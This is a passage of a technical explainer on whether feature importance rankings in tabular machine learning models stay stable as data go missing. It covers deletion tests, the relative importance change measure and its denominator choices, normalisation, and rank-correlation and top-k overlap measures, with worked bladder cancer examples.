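# Measuring whether feature importance rankings stay stable as data go missing

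## Feature importance, missing data and the deletion test

Machine learning models that work on tables, such as hospital records or credit files, make a prediction about each case from its row of values. Each column is a feature, such as age, a blood test result or years of smoking. The more accurate models often combine hundreds of small rules, too many for anyone to read, so users usually look at a list of features ranked by how much each one matters to the model. Real tables also have gaps, because patients skip questions and laboratories lose samples. A model trained on a table with more gaps can produce a different ranking even though nothing about the disease or the borrowers has changed.

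Andrys-Ölek, Tworek and colleagues (2026), in *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making*, point out that applied studies seldom check whether feature importance rankings stay stable as data go missing. They ranked markers of bladder cancer in 568 patients and suggest basing a screening panel on the top-ranked markers. If losing a few more samples would have put other markers at the top, the panel depends partly on luck. They tested stability with a method from Capała, Tworek and Sousa (2024), *Preservation of Feature Stability in Machine Learning under Data Uncertainty*, which involves deleting values on purpose, retraining the model, and measuring how far the importance scores move.

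### From one patient to a ranking

A feature attribution is a score for how much an input feature contributed, either to one prediction (a local score) or to the model's predictions overall (a global score, or feature importance). Suppose a model computes a risk score by adding 0.02 for each year of age, 0.01 for each year of smoking and 0.08 for each unit of a protein in the urine. For a linear model like this with independent features, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives a feature's local attribution as its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average, $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$. In the example below, the average patient is 65, has smoked for 20 years and has a protein level of 2.

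| Patient | Age | Years smoked | Protein | Score for age | Score for smoking | Score for protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 1 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 1 | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| C | 70 | 10 | 5 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.24 |
| D | 80 | 30 | 1 | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.08 |
| Mean size, ignoring sign | | | | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Each row except the last explains one prediction. Patient C's risk score is 0.24 above the average, and the three attributions add up to exactly that. The bottom row averages the absolute values of the attributions in each column, which ranks age first globally, then smoking, then protein. Absolute values are needed because the signed attributions in every column here average to zero.

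Protein comes last in this ranking, yet it is the main reason for patient C's high score. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in real data. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, they modelled the risk of death for 14,407 people and found medical tests with low global importance that mattered a great deal for a few individuals. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) warns against relying too heavily on such averages, particularly when the explanation is meant to check fairness.

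### The importance scores

Few useful models are linear, and in the others a feature's contribution depends on which features the model already has. The Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, deals with this by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that feature $i$ brings:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

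Here $F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is a subset without feature $i$, and $f(S)$ is the prediction to expect when only the values in $S$ are known. SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee built on this formula, is now a common source of local scores. The **mean absolute Shapley value** averages their sizes over $n$ records, as in the bottom row of the table:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \big|\phi_i^{(r)}\big|$$

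(One of the properties that Lundberg and Lee require of an attribution goes by the name "missingness". It means that a feature absent from the simplified input gets a score of zero, and has little to do with gaps in a dataset.)

**Impurity reduction** is the usual built-in score of a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the records with questions such as "is the protein above 3?", and each useful split leaves groups that are less mixed between, say, cancer and no cancer. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) defines a feature's score as the total fall in this mixing from splits on that feature, with each split weighted by the share of records that reach it, averaged over all trees. Capała and colleagues used the version in the scikit-learn software library, which also normalises the scores, so when one feature's score falls, others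 rise.

**Gain** is the counterpart in boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. It measures how much the splits on a feature reduced the model's loss, but software packages calculate it differently. In XGBoost's *Python API Reference*, "gain" is the average over a feature's splits and "total_gain" is the sum, while the documentation of LightGBM, a rival package, uses "gain" for the sum. This difference can reverse a ranking. A feature with one split worth 50 ranks above a feature with twenty splits worth 5 each by average gain, but below it by total gain. Andrys-Ölek and colleagues describe both packages as reporting the average, which does not match LightGBM's definition.

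**Permutation importance** works with any model. The analyst shuffles one column, so that each patient gets somebody else's value, and records how much the prediction error rises. The increase measures how much that one model relies on the feature. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) stress in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that a feature important to one accurate model may be unimportant to another.

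Several of the published comparisons depend on one more score, which comes from CACTUS. This classifier sorts each feature's values into a few categories and calculates how probable each category is within each class. (Capała and colleagues tested an earlier version, under the name "previously proposed approach".) CACTUS scores a feature by how far these probabilities differ between the classes, averaged over the categories. With two classes and two categories, the score is a single difference. If 70% of cancer patients and 40% of the others have a high protein level, protein scores 0.30.

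### How values go missing

Statisticians sort gaps by what causes them.

- **Missing completely at random (MCAR)**: the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the data. A laboratory drops a rack of samples, and the patients concerned are no different from the rest.
- **Missing at random (MAR)**: the chance of a gap depends only on values that the analyst can see. Doctors order the urine test less often for younger patients, and every patient's age is on file.
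- **Missing not at random (MNAR)**: the chance of a gap depends on the unseen value itself. Heavy smokers leave the question about smoking blank because the answer embarrasses them.

The term "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading, since it describes gaps that follow a pattern. MAR is also hard to distinguish from MNAR in practice, because doing so would require the missing values.

The simplest way to handle the gaps is to drop every row that has one, which statisticians call complete-case analysis. This works for tables with few features but fails badly when there are many. The bladder cancer table has 89 features. If each value had an independent 10% chance of going missing, a row would have no gaps with probability $0.9^{89}$, less than one in ten thousand, and most likely none of the 568 patients would remain.

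The alternative is imputation, or filling the gaps with estimates. The crudest form fills them with a constant or the column's mean. Multiple imputation predicts each missing value several times from the patient's other values, and the spread between the filled tables reflects how uncertain the estimates are. A widely used version is MICE (multiple imputation by chained equations), which cycles through the incomplete columns and predicts each one from the other columns.

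Some models handle missing values directly. At each split, XGBoost learns which branch to use for records with a missing value. When a patient has no value for a feature, CACTUS leaves that feature out of its calculation for that patient.

Advice on these treatments conflicts. *AICO* (2025), a paper on significance tests for features, relays the argument that mean filling distorts the relations between features, and therefore their ranking, while complete-case analysis avoids the problem. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) cites a random forest study by Hapfelmeier and Ulm that recommends against complete-case analysis. The missingness mechanism explains some of this conflict, because when gaps depend on the data, dropping rows changes the population that the importance scores describe. A stability test therefore also tests the treatment, and a change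 in the ranking may come from the model, the filling method or both.

### The deletion test

In the deletion test, $s_i(d)$ is the importance of feature $i$ after the experimenter deletes a share $d$ of the values.

1. Train the model on the data as they stand and compute the baseline scores $s_i(0)$ for all features.
2. Choose a missingness level $d$, say 10%, and delete that share of the values at random.
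3. Treat the gaps in the chosen way and train the model again from scratch.
4. Compute $s_i(d)$ with the same importance score as before.
5. Compare the new scores with the baseline, then repeat at higher levels.

Capała and colleagues deleted 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of every column in 15 datasets, but left the 50% level out of their stability results because every method had become very unstable at that level. Andrys-Ölek and colleagues used 10%, 20% and 30%. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues deleted 20% to 80% in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) and averaged ten repetitions of each experiment. All three groups deleted values completely at random. That is the easiest mechanism to simulate and probably the least demanding test, so a good result is only weak evidence of stability when values are missing for a reason, such as smokers being too embarrassed to report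 that they smoke.

In the bladder cancer data, between 3% and 24% of the values in each biomarker column were already missing before the deletion test. So $d$ counts only the added gaps, and $s_i(0)$ is the importance in the available data, which may differ from the importance in complete data. With Shapley values or permutation importance, the experimenter must also decide whether to score the retrained model on intact records or on records with gaps, since the two can give different answers.

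The deletion test retrains the model, unlike much of the work on robust explanations. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) divides that work by what changes: the input, the model, or the settings of the explanation method. Studies of changed inputs keep the model fixed and slightly change the record it receives. A deletion test trains a new model at every level, so it is closest to the studies of changed models, but those studies make sure that the new model predicts about as well as the old one. A deletion test doesn't ensure this, and accuracy often falls as $d$ grows, so some of the movement in the scores may come from a worse model.

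### Sizes, order and membership

Comparing $s_i(0)$ with $s_i(d)$ shows whether the sizes of the scores changed, whether the order of the features changed, and whether the same features still make up the top group. The answers can differ within a single experiment. In the bladder cancer study, CACTUS gave the urine protein cystatin-B a score of 0.229 at baseline and 0.220 after 30% deletion, a drop of about 4%. Its rank still rose from tenth to second, because the features above it lost much more. Haematuria (blood in the urine), for example, fell from 0.304 to 0.206, and from first place to fifth. Nine of the top ten features at baseline were still in the top ten after deletion.

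Importance scores are hard to compare between models because they come in different units. On the same patients, the top feature scored 0.304 in CACTUS and 390.4 in LightGBM. Studies therefore use relative change, which is the change in a feature's importance divided by its typical importance.

Two features with nearly equal scores can swap ranks after a tiny change. Correlated features are especially prone to this, because a model can use either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a simulation with ten features in two groups of five, where features within a group had a correlation of 0.9. Across 30 trained models, the ranking was already unstable for 12 of the 20 within-group pairs when no data were missing, and it was unstable for all 20 once 10% of the values were missing completely at random.

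Membership is the least strict of the three. In a California housing dataset, Vo and colleagues found that latitude, longitude and median income were the top three features at every missingness level and with every treatment. Their order changed, however, from latitude first on the original data to median income first under every treatment at 20% missing.

Which of these matters depends on who is reading the list. A clinician may look only at the top ten features and order tests accordingly, as Andrys-Ölek and colleagues expect. For that purpose, which features make the list matters far more than small differences in their scores. An auditor checking how heavily a lending model relies on sex or postcode cares about the size of the scores, and has reason to be suspicious of convenient changes. Mishra and colleagues note that a bad actor can present a model at audit that is as accurate as the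 original but whose explanations hide its bias. If a sensitive feature falls in the ranking between audits, the auditor needs to know whether a few more gaps in the data alone could explain the drop.

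## The mean and spread of relative importance change

Comparing importance scores one feature at a time becomes cumbersome when there are many datasets or many columns, so Capała and colleagues reduced the movement of each score to a single ratio. They take the distance between a feature's score at missingness level $d$ and its baseline score, and divide it by the feature's average score over all levels:

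$$c_i(d) = \frac{|s_i(d) - s_i(0)|}{\bar{s}_i}, \qquad \bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{d'} s_i(d')$$

Here $L$ is the number of levels. This ratio is the **relative importance change**. It is 0 if the score does not change and 0.5 if the score moves by half its usual size. The numerator is an absolute value, so a rise and a fall of the same size give the same distance. The division removes the units, so you can plot scores from different models on the same chart.

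The definition does not specify whether the average over levels includes the baseline. The calculations below include it, so the denominator can be zero only for a feature that scores zero at every level.

### Two biomarkers in two models

The measure can be calculated from the bladder cancer tables of Andrys-Ölek and colleagues. For example, the four CACTUS scores for NSE (neuron-specific enolase), a protein measured in the patients' urine, average 0.2495. The score differed from the baseline by 0.016 after 10% deletion, 0.065 after 20% and 0.069 after 30%. Dividing each difference by 0.2495 gives 0.06, 0.26 and 0.28, with a mean of 0.20.

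| Feature and model | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average score | Mean relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSE, CACTUS | 0.279 | 0.295 | 0.214 | 0.210 | 0.2495 | 0.20 |
| NSE, LightGBM | 390.4 | 309.3 | 251.5 | 152.6 | 275.95 | 0.55 |
| Haematuria, CACTUS | 0.304 | 0.257 | 0.186 | 0.206 | 0.2383 | 0.37 |
| Haematuria, LightGBM | 169.2 | 163.4 | 115.7 | 121.7 | 142.5 | 0.25 |

Judged by mean change, LightGBM looks nearly three times as unstable as CACTUS on NSE. In LightGBM, NSE started with twice the score of the second feature and ended in fourth place. On haematuria, CACTUS looks less stable, with a mean change about 1.5 times that of LightGBM. Much of that gap comes from the results at 10% missing data, where haematuria's score in LightGBM had barely moved. At 30%, the score had fallen by similar proportions in both models, 32% in CACTUS and 28% in LightGBM.

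Anyone who wants to recommend either model can find a biomarker that supports it. A fair comparison has to combine many features, and the result depends on how the ratio treats each one.

### What to divide by

Capała and colleagues wanted to divide each feature's importance change by a number of the same order of magnitude as its importance, so that a small percentage change in a strong feature would not outweigh a large one in a weak feature. The natural choice is the baseline score, which gives the ordinary percentage change. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used it in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* when comparing explanation methods whose scores have very different ranges.

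Capała's group rejected the baseline because it breaks the symmetry between rises and falls. A score that goes from 1 to 2 has changed by 100%, while a score that goes from 2 to 1 has changed by only 50%. They are right about that, but their own denominator does not restore the symmetry. With several levels it tips the balance the other way. Suppose a score changes once, at 10% missing, and then keeps its new value at 20% and 30%:

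| Denominator | Rise from 1 to 2 | Fall from 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average over the four levels | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Feature's highest score at any level | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the baseline and the new score | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Three of the four scores in the average come from after the change, so the average is close to the new score. When the score falls, the average is therefore small, and dividing by it makes the ratio large. With only one level besides the baseline, the average is the midpoint of the old and new scores, and this problem disappears.

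The asymmetry is greatest at the extremes. With four levels, a feature that drops to zero at every later level gets a ratio of 4, and a feature that rises from zero to any constant score gets 1.33. With $L$ levels, these values are $L$ and $L/(L-1)$. The maximum therefore depends on the number of levels the experimenter chose. It is 4 for the bladder cancer study, which used four levels, and 5 for the earlier study, which used five, so a mean of 0.4 in one is not equivalent to a mean of 0.4 in the other.

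Capała and colleagues also considered dividing by "the highest obtained feature importance" but rejected it as more sensitive to outliers. The phrase could mean the feature's own highest score across the levels or the highest score of any feature. The second reading would defeat their purpose, because changes in weak features would shrink almost to zero. Under the first reading, a simple example supports their objection. If a feature scores 1 at baseline and 1.2 at every other level, its relative change is about 0.17 with either denominator. If an outlier then raises the last score to 6, the relative change at 10% missing drops to 0.09 with the average and 0.03 with the maximum, even though the score there is still 1.2. The average is more robust, but the outlier still distorts the result considerably.

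The change at one level also depends, oddly, on the scores at all the others. In that example, LightGBM's score for NSE fell from 390.4 to 309.3 after 10% deletion. If the experiment had stopped there, the relative change at 10% would have been 0.23. Adding the 20% level raises it to 0.26, and adding the 30% level raises it to 0.29, even though the two scores being compared stay the same. Dividing by the midpoint of the two scores avoids this, treats rises and falls alike, and limits the result to at most 2.

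In the bladder cancer example, none of these choices changes which model looks steadier:

| Denominator | NSE, CACTUS | NSE, LightGBM | Haematuria, CACTUS | Haematuria, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over levels | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Baseline score | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Feature's highest score | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Midpoint | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Dividing by the baseline instead of the average does change the sizes. For example, the apparent instability of NSE in LightGBM falls by almost a third. The choice of denominator matters mainly when two models are close, or when one model's scores mostly rise and the other's mostly fall.

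### Mean, spread and three cases

To describe a whole model, Capała and colleagues average the relative change over all features and levels, and add the standard deviation of the same values. For $p$ features,

$$M = \frac{1}{p(L-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{d>0} c_i(d), \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{p(L-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{d>0}\big(c_i(d) - M\big)^2}$$

The sums exclude the baseline, where the change is zero by definition. Andrys-Ölek and colleagues use the same approach but average over only the ten most important features of each model.

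The spread is there because very different behaviour can produce the same mean. If ten features each change by 0.2, the mean is 0.2 and the spread is zero. If nine features stay put and the tenth changes by 2.0, the mean is still 0.2, but the spread is 0.6. Capała and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **High mean, high spread.** The changes are "virtually random", and any agreement with the baseline is a matter of luck.
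- **Low mean, high spread.** Importance is fairly consistent overall, but some features may change visibly even with less than 20% of the values missing.
- **Low mean, low spread.** The importance of the features hardly changes, even with 20% missing.

They set no thresholds for "high" and "low", so the cases work best for comparing models on one dataset. The description of the first case is also too strong, because a high mean and a high spread could come from random scores or just as well from an orderly process in which the weak features fade out one after another and the strong ones stay. Telling these apart requires a reference value for randomness. Agarwal and colleagues included one in their experiments, a control that assigned importance at random. A deletion test could provide one by shuffling the scores among the features at each level and computing $M$ and $S$ again.

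The list does not include a high mean with a low spread. This combination occurs when the importance of every feature changes by about the same proportion, so the ranking may not have changed.

Drawing $S$ as an error bar can also mislead, because relative change cannot be negative and its values usually bunch near zero with a long tail of large ones. A mean of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives a bar that starts at −0.1, which no feature can reach. The bar shows how much the features differ from each other, not the margin of error for the mean. With only a handful of features, the spread is itself a rough estimate.

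### What pooling hides

Features and levels enter $M$ and $S$ in the same way, so two different kinds of instability can give the same result. Here are the relative changes of three features in two invented models.

| Feature | Model P, 10% | Model P, 20% | Model P, 30% | Model Q, 10% | Model Q, 20% | Model Q, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
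| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both models have a mean relative importance change of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.16. A hospital that expects to lose about 10% of its values could use model P without much worry. In model Q, feature 3 is unreliable as soon as any values are missing, while feature 1 stays reliable throughout. The remedy for P is more complete records, and the remedy for Q is to rely less on one feature.

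The simplest way to recover this information is to plot a curve for each feature, or at least give the mean at each level. In the bladder cancer tables, six features stay in CACTUS's top ten at all four levels, and five stay in LightGBM's. Their relative changes are as follows.

| | CACTUS, six features | LightGBM, five features |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at 10% | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Mean at 20% | 0.22 | 0.35 |
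| Mean at 30% | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Mean over all levels | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Standard deviation | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Median | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Largest single change | 0.50 (haematuria at 20%) | 0.86 (NSE at 30%) |

CACTUS does better than LightGBM on every row. The means by level show a pattern hidden by the pooled mean: CACTUS's advantage is largest at 10% missing, where its scores have hardly moved and LightGBM's have already changed by more than a quarter, and it shrinks at higher levels. All these numbers probably make both models look more stable than they are, because they exclude any feature that dropped out of the top ten at any level.

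Curves can also reveal a threshold. In *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) repeatedly halved a synthetic dataset, removing whole records instead of single values, and averaged the results over 100 resampled copies at each size. They plotted the stability of the ranking against the model's AUC, an accuracy measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Stability declined slowly while the AUC was above roughly 0.8 and rapidly below it. A mean over all the sample sizes would have obscured this change. Plotting stability against AUC is worth doing in a deletion test too, since it shows whether importance changes while the model still predicts well or only once it has begun to fail.

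The median is a useful companion to the mean when a few features have extreme ratios. In the table above the two hardly differ, but with all 89 features they might differ a great deal. The worst feature answers a stricter question, and an auditor who cares about one sensitive feature may prefer it to any average. Agarwal and colleagues built the worst case into their measure for single predictions. For a record $x$ and slightly altered copies $x'$, with explanations $e_x$ and $e_{x'}$, their *relative input stability* is

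$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{e_x - e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x - x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The double bars denote the length of a vector, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero when the copy is almost identical to the original. Despite the name, a high value means an unstable explanation. A maximum tends to grow with the number of features, so in a deletion test the worst case among 89 features is not comparable with the worst case among ten.

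Their denominator expresses the change in the explanation relative to the size of the disturbance, whereas $M$ gives the same weight to a change of 0.3 after 1% deletion as after 20%. A deletion test could be refined in the same way by dividing each $c_i(d)$ by $d$. For NSE in LightGBM this gives 0.29, 0.25 and 0.29 per ten percentage points, which is close to a steady decline. For haematuria in CACTUS it gives 0.20, 0.25 and 0.14, so most of the change had occurred by 20% deletion.

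### Shrinking scores and tiny scores

Suppose that every score in a model halves as soon as values go missing and then stays there. The ratios between the features' scores don't change, so a ranked list of the features stays the same. With four levels, every feature still has a relative change of $0.5/0.625 = 0.8$, so the mean is 0.8 and the spread is zero.

Something like this happened in the bladder cancer data, where the sum of CACTUS's ten highest scores fell by 21%, from 2.54 at baseline to 2.01 after 30% deletion. LightGBM's total fell by 10%. Part of the change in the scores for NSE and haematuria therefore reflects a general decline and is weak evidence about their standing among the other features.

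Weak features cause a different distortion. A score that rises from 0.001 to 0.003 has a relative change of 1.0 (with one level besides the baseline), while a score that rises from 0.300 to 0.302 has a relative change of less than 0.01, although both rose by 0.002. Wide tables usually have many features that hardly matter, and these can dominate the mean. If ten of 89 features fall from 0.250 to 0.240 and the other 79 rise from 0.001 to 0.003, the mean relative change is 0.89, which looks very large even though the scores of the top ten features barely changed.

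One fix is to add up the changes and the scores first, then divide. The total absolute change in this example is 0.258 and the total of the average scores is 2.608, so the pooled ratio is 0.10. Ecologists know dividing feature by feature as the Canberra distance and dividing the totals as the Bray–Curtis distance. Lee and colleagues used both on ranks, but they work equally well on scores. The drawback of Bray–Curtis, which Capała and colleagues wanted to avoid, is that a weak feature can double or vanish without visibly changing the result.

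### Choosing the top ten first

Averaging over only the leading features, as Andrys-Ölek and colleagues do, excludes the tiny scores. But it introduces a bias if the analyst picks those features by their baseline scores. Some features score highly partly because they matter and partly because of random variation in the baseline training run, and that variation seldom recurs in other runs.

Suppose 20 features all have a true importance of 0.20, and each training run randomly adds or subtracts 0.05 from each feature's importance. In the baseline run, ten features get 0.25 and ten get 0.15, and the analyst selects the ten with 0.25. In the next run, about half of those ten stay at 0.25 and the rest fall to 0.15. Their average drops from 0.25 to about 0.20, a decline of about 20%, even though no values were deleted. The selected features already had the highest possible score, so none of them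 could rise, and the features that did rise were not selected.

The bladder cancer scores fit this pattern. All of CACTUS's top ten features at baseline had lower scores after 30% deletion, as did eight of LightGBM's top ten. Scores also shrank in general, which would have the same effect, so the tables alone are not enough to tell how much of the decline comes from selection. Whatever the cause, the direction of change affects the measure, because dividing by the average score across deletion levels gives a fall a larger ratio than a rise of the same size.

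An analyst can avoid the bias by choosing the features beforehand, for example from an earlier study, or by including every feature that reaches the top ten at any level of missingness, so that features that rose are counted as well as those that fell. This would also make models easier to compare. If each model's average covers its own top ten features, the averages may differ because one model relies on features that have few missing values or vary little between patients.

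### Normalising the scores within each level

Uniform shrinking has a simple cure, which is to replace each score by its share of the total at the same level:

$$\tilde{s}_i(d) = \frac{s_i(d)}{\sum_j s_j(d)}$$

If all the scores halve, the shares stay the same and the relative change is zero. The published bladder cancer tables list ten features per level, so the following shares are calculated from the top-ten total and give only a rough idea of the shares across all 89 features.

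| Feature and model | Mean change of raw scores | Mean change of shares |
|---|---|---|
| NSE, CACTUS | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| NSE, LightGBM | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Haematuria, CACTUS | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Haematuria, LightGBM | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Most of the change in NSE's importance in CACTUS disappears, as does almost half of the change in haematuria's. CACTUS is still steadier than the other model on NSE and less steady on haematuria, but the difference on haematuria is now much smaller, at 0.20 for CACTUS and 0.15 for the other model.

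Normalisation also affects whether the earlier comparison was fair. The random forest and boosting scores that Capała and colleagues took from scikit-learn already add up to one, but CACTUS's scores do not. A general decline in scores could therefore raise the mean for CACTUS but not for the other methods, so in this respect the comparison put the group's own method at a disadvantage.

Shares have a drawback too, because a change in one feature's score changes the shares of all the others. Suppose three features score 6, 2 and 2 at baseline, and the first falls to 2 while the other two stay the same. The raw relative changes are 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.33. As shares, the scores go from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to a third each. The two unchanged features then have a relative change of 0.5 each, and the mean rises to 0.52. Shares also hide a real loss when all the scores fall because the model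 has become worse at telling the classes apart. Reporting the total score at each level next to the shares would show this loss.

### Flat scores

The last weakness affects comparisons between models the most, and normalising does not fix it. The further apart the scores are, the more a score has to change before its feature changes rank. At baseline, CACTUS's top ten scores range from 0.304 down to 0.229, and LightGBM's from 390.4 down to 76.1. If the first and tenth features swapped scores, the ranking would change in the same way in both models, but each of the two features would have a relative change of 0.28 in CACTUS and 1.35 in LightGBM (again with one level besides the baseline).

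Randomly reassigning CACTUS's ten baseline scores among the same ten features would change each feature's score by an average of 11% of the mean score, compared with 59% for LightGBM. A mean relative change of 0.11 in CACTUS is therefore compatible with a random ranking, even though it would look like excellent stability. A low mean is thus weaker evidence of a stable ranking for CACTUS than the same mean would be for LightGBM.

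Relative importance change could make a failing model look good. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which lower performance tended to flatten the distribution of importance scores. Once the scores are nearly equal, features can swap ranks with almost no relative change in their scores.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) also reports that repeated explanations of the same predictions can give features similar importance values but rank them differently. The share of explanation pairs that exceeded the study's limit on Euclidean distance rounded to 0%. On the GMSC credit dataset, however, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs with randomly sampled background data, and in 32.0% with a better sampling method.

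A more informative yardstick for the order is the gap between neighbouring features. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run an explanation method many times, estimate the distribution of each feature's scores, and measure how little two distributions overlap. Their distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap at all. If both are normal with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means lie $\Delta$ apart, it equals

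$$\frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that repeated training scattered the scores in both bladder cancer models by 5% of the top score. The top two features in CACTUS are 0.007 apart, which gives a distance of 0.31, so their order would mean little. The top two in LightGBM are 198.4 apart, and the distance is practically 1.

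Conti and colleagues call an explanation *k*-stable if *k* is the largest number of top-ranked features that are all separated from each other by at least a chosen threshold. They ran each explainer 50 times per record on a fixed model, so the score distributions reflect only the explainer's randomness. On two of their four datasets, SHAP returned practically the same scores every time and reached the maximum distance for every pair of features adjacent in the ranking, however close their scores were. To apply this method to missing data, an experimenter would have to delete values and retrain the model many times at each level of missingness, then use the spread of those scores instead.

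## Rank correlation and overlap of the leading features

Doctors and auditors often receive a ranking without the scores behind it, so they notice instability only when features change places or drop off the list. Rank correlation measures changes in the order of the features, and top-k overlap measures changes in which features are in the top k. Neither uses the sizes of the scores.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

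Spearman's rho compares each feature's rank in one list with its rank in the other. If $D_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and $p$ is the number of features, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{p(p^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Its formula sums the squared changes in rank, so one feature that moves eight places adds as much to the sum as 64 features that move one place each.

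Kendall's tau works with pairs of features. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same feature ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{p(p-1)/2}$$

A tau of 0.5 means that three quarters of the feature pairs kept their order. A feature that jumps eight places reverses only eight pairs, so tau penalizes a single large jump less than rho does. The two coefficients are on different scales, so a rho from one study cannot be compared with a tau from another.

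With many retrained models, an analyst can average rho over all pairs of rankings. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability*, prove that this average depends only on how much each feature's rank varies between runs, and that its expected value is zero for random rankings, whatever the number of features. Stability scores based on the Canberra distance rise with the number of features even when the rankings are random, so an analyst cannot use them to compare a list of 20 features with a list of 89.

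Ties need care, because tree models give a score of exactly zero to every feature they never use. For rho, the usual method gives tied features the average of the ranks they occupy and then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. The formula above is exact only without ties. For tau, a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and there are two ways to proceed. Tau-a keeps the denominator as it is, which gives the average tau over every possible way of breaking the ties. Tau-b reduces the denominator to allow for the information that the ties have removed:

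$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_1)(N - T_2)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two lists. Corsi and Urbano (2024) explain in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that tau-a suits comparisons with a reference ranking and tau-b suits comparisons between two rankings of equal standing. The baseline in a deletion test comes first but is not known to be correct, so tau-b is probably the better choice.

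The worst option is to let the software break ties by column order. Corsi and Urbano found that a similar shortcut in search results, sorting tied documents by ID, inflates similarity because the tied documents end up in the same order in both lists. If 40 of 89 features score zero in both runs, column order would create 780 concordant pairs from features that neither model used, about a fifth of the 3,916 total pairs.

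Rho and tau also weight every part of the list equally. Swapping the first and second features lowers either coefficient as much as swapping the 88th and 89th, and most features in a wide table rank far from the top. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, demonstrates the problem on about four million Wikipedia pages, ranked once by incoming links and once by PageRank, Google's original measure of a page's importance. The two top-20 lists are almost the same, yet tau over all pages is only 0.75. Among pages with one or two incoming links, tau drops to 0.31, and these pages are so numerous that their noise lowers the overall figure.

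### Giving the top of the list more weight

Vigna's remedy is to give each pair of features a weight $w_{ij}$. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores of feature $i$ before and after deletion, the weighted tau is

$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{sgn}(a_i - a_j)\,\mathrm{sgn}(b_i - b_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{sgn}(a_i - a_j)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{sgn}(b_i - b_j)^2}}$$

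The function sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero, so tied pairs contribute zero, as they do in tau-b. With all weights equal to 1, the formula is tau-b. A simple weighting gives the feature at rank $r$ a weight of $1/r$ and weights each pair by the sum of its two features' weights. With 89 features, the pair ranked 1 and 2 then counts about 66 times as much as the pair ranked 88 and 89.

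Spearman's rho has a similar variant, which replaces each rank with a "Savage score". With 89 features, the top-ranked feature gets 5.07, the second 4.07 and the last 0.01. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) reviews several more weighted coefficients, many of them from research on search engines.

Search engines also gave rise to rank-biased overlap. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists that are incomplete or share only some of their members, which describes most published feature rankings. It starts from the agreement $A_h$, the share of features that the two lists have in common down to depth $h$, and averages this over all depths with weights that shrink by a constant factor:

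$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1 - q)\sum_{h=1}^{\infty} q^{\,h-1} A_h$$

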